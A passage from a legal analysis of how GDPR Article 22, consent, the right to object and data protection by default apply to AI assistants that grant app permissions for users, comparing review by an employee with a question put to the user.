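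The exemption does not cover the companies that receive the data, whether the user or her software granted the permission.

### Does the user have to switch automation on?

Morel and Fischer-Hübner argued in 2023 that users should have to enable fully automated features themselves, partly because of Article 22. In their 2025 review with Leonardo Horn Iwaya, they take a narrower view of the duties on automated decisions. They apply the duty to explain an assistant's logic where someone other than the user is the assistant's controller, and they expect that legal requirements for transparent AI will not apply to most assistants.

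*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies Article 22 to an agent's action if the action is solely automated, and holds the controller that deployed the agent responsible. This approach works when a company's agent closes a customer's account, but leaves open how Article 22 applies when the customer's own agent closes it.

Under the 2023 argument, the pharmacy app's user could invoke Article 22 wherever the assistant runs. Under the 2025 view, she could do so only if a company controls the assistant. The 2025 view is more convincing because Article 22(3) requires a controller that can provide a human reviewer. Under either view, the decision must have a significant effect, which excludes most permissions.

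The requirement that users switch automation on themselves does not depend on Article 22. Data protection by default supports it, because an assistant that granted requests from the start could disclose more data than an app needed before the user had chosen anything. Morel and Fischer-Hübner raise a related concern about software that automatically makes a user's stated preferences more permissive. They are less worried about changes that protect the user, such as a security system revoking an app's access when it detects a serious risk.

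If Article 22 applies, switching the assistant on could count as explicit consent under paragraph 2, provided the operator explains what the assistant will decide and asks for an express statement. The user knows who operates the assistant and what she wants it to do, so her consent can be specific and informed. It allows the operator to automate the decision but does not allow the pharmacy or any later recipient to use her data on the basis of consent. The operator would still have to provide a human reviewer.

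### An employee's review and a question to the user

Under Article 22(3), a person working for the controller reviews a decision after the software has made it, whereas an assistant prompts its user before acting when its confidence in a decision is low. These two kinds of human involvement correct different mistakes.

| Mistake | Review by an employee | Question to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misjudges what she wants | The employee has to ask her | She can correct it if the assistant asks |
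| The assistant is confident and wrong | The employee can correct the setting once she complains | She never sees the question |
| The assistant has put her in the wrong group | The employee can correct the group and prevent further errors | She can correct only the decisions she sees |
| An app has already received her location | The employee cannot take it back | She could have prevented the disclosure |
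| The platform thinks an adult is 16 | The employee can weigh her evidence | Her word is not enough, because a minor could say the same |
| The agent accepts a fee she dislikes | Only the restaurant's employee can waive it | She could have declined it |

Whether the pharmacy app should have the user's location depends mainly on what she wants, which the employee reviewing the decision doesn't know. Under WP251, the reviewer should consider any information she adds, and here her answer would normally determine the outcome. The reviewer might also have to look through her past choices, which would reduce the privacy that the assistant was supposed to protect.

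An employee is more useful when the system itself is at fault. If an update makes an assistant grant location access to every health app, thousands of users may each see one strange permission, or none, so asking each of them more questions would not reveal the pattern. A company that examines a few complaints together can find the cause and correct it for everyone.

Asking the user works only if the agent asks at the right time and describes the choice accurately. Jenkins and colleagues mention an agent that learns what its user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path, but they regard the threshold for asking as an open question. Freiberger leaves open who is responsible if an agent misinterprets a privacy policy. If the agent tells the user that a pharmacy keeps her location for a day when the policy allows a year, her approval is not informed, even though a human made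 the final choice.

Her confirmation can also affect whether Article 22 applies, because a decision she really makes is not solely automated. The AEPD describes designs ranging from agents that propose actions for a person to carry out, to agents that act while a person merely observes. Article 22 is most likely to matter when the person merely observes.

It is harder to say whether Article 22 applies when a user confirms an assistant's prompts by reflex. Her involvement might be only symbolic, like that of Uber's fraud team. But Uber could train its reviewers and give them more time, whereas an assistant's operator can only change how often the assistant asks and what it shows. Morel and colleagues call for research into whether users trust an assistant's recommendations too readily, because such trust could reduce their autonomy even when they confirm every choice.

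### Protection without Article 22

Where Article 22 does not apply, the rules on consent still provide much of the user's protection, whether or not the software's choice has a significant effect. Under these rules, a company does not get a legal ground for processing personal data just because an extension clicked for a user who wasn't informed, or because a phone's settings permit access. If the pharmacy app's developer uses location to infer an illness, it will usually need explicit consent. The user can withdraw any consent she has given.

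The right to object is more useful against age prediction. If a platform relies on its legitimate interests to profile users, an adult can object, for instance because her job in a school makes the prediction unreliable. To continue, the platform has to show a compelling ground, and it may well argue that protecting children is one.

The EDPB's statement also contains protections that do not depend on Article 22. Before processing any data to check age, services should tell users how to challenge a wrong result. They should offer another method to people who cannot or do not want to use the usual one, and should not reuse the data for personalised advertising. Checking every user's age for risk-free content suitable for everyone would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality.

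A user can also challenge the profile behind a decision. According to WP251, the rights to correct and erase data cover both the information used to build a profile and the resulting category. If a company's assistant has wrongly classified her as "unconcerned", she can ask to see that label and have it corrected. Correcting it could prevent many bad permission grants, which makes it more useful to her than a human review of one permission.

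Data protection by default limits how personal data is used before the user does anything. A pharmacy app that finds the nearest branch should not record a user's movements all day, even if her software assistant has granted it full access.

These rules do little about the restaurant's fee, for which she would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

They also do little about a badly designed assistant that runs only on her phone. Article 25 binds controllers, and recital 78 only encourages product makers to take data protection into account. Morel and Fischer-Hübner think fully automated decisions should be very transparent and easy to correct, but the GDPR does not impose that duty on a maker that never handles her data. She can switch the assistant off and take action against companies that misuse what it gave them.
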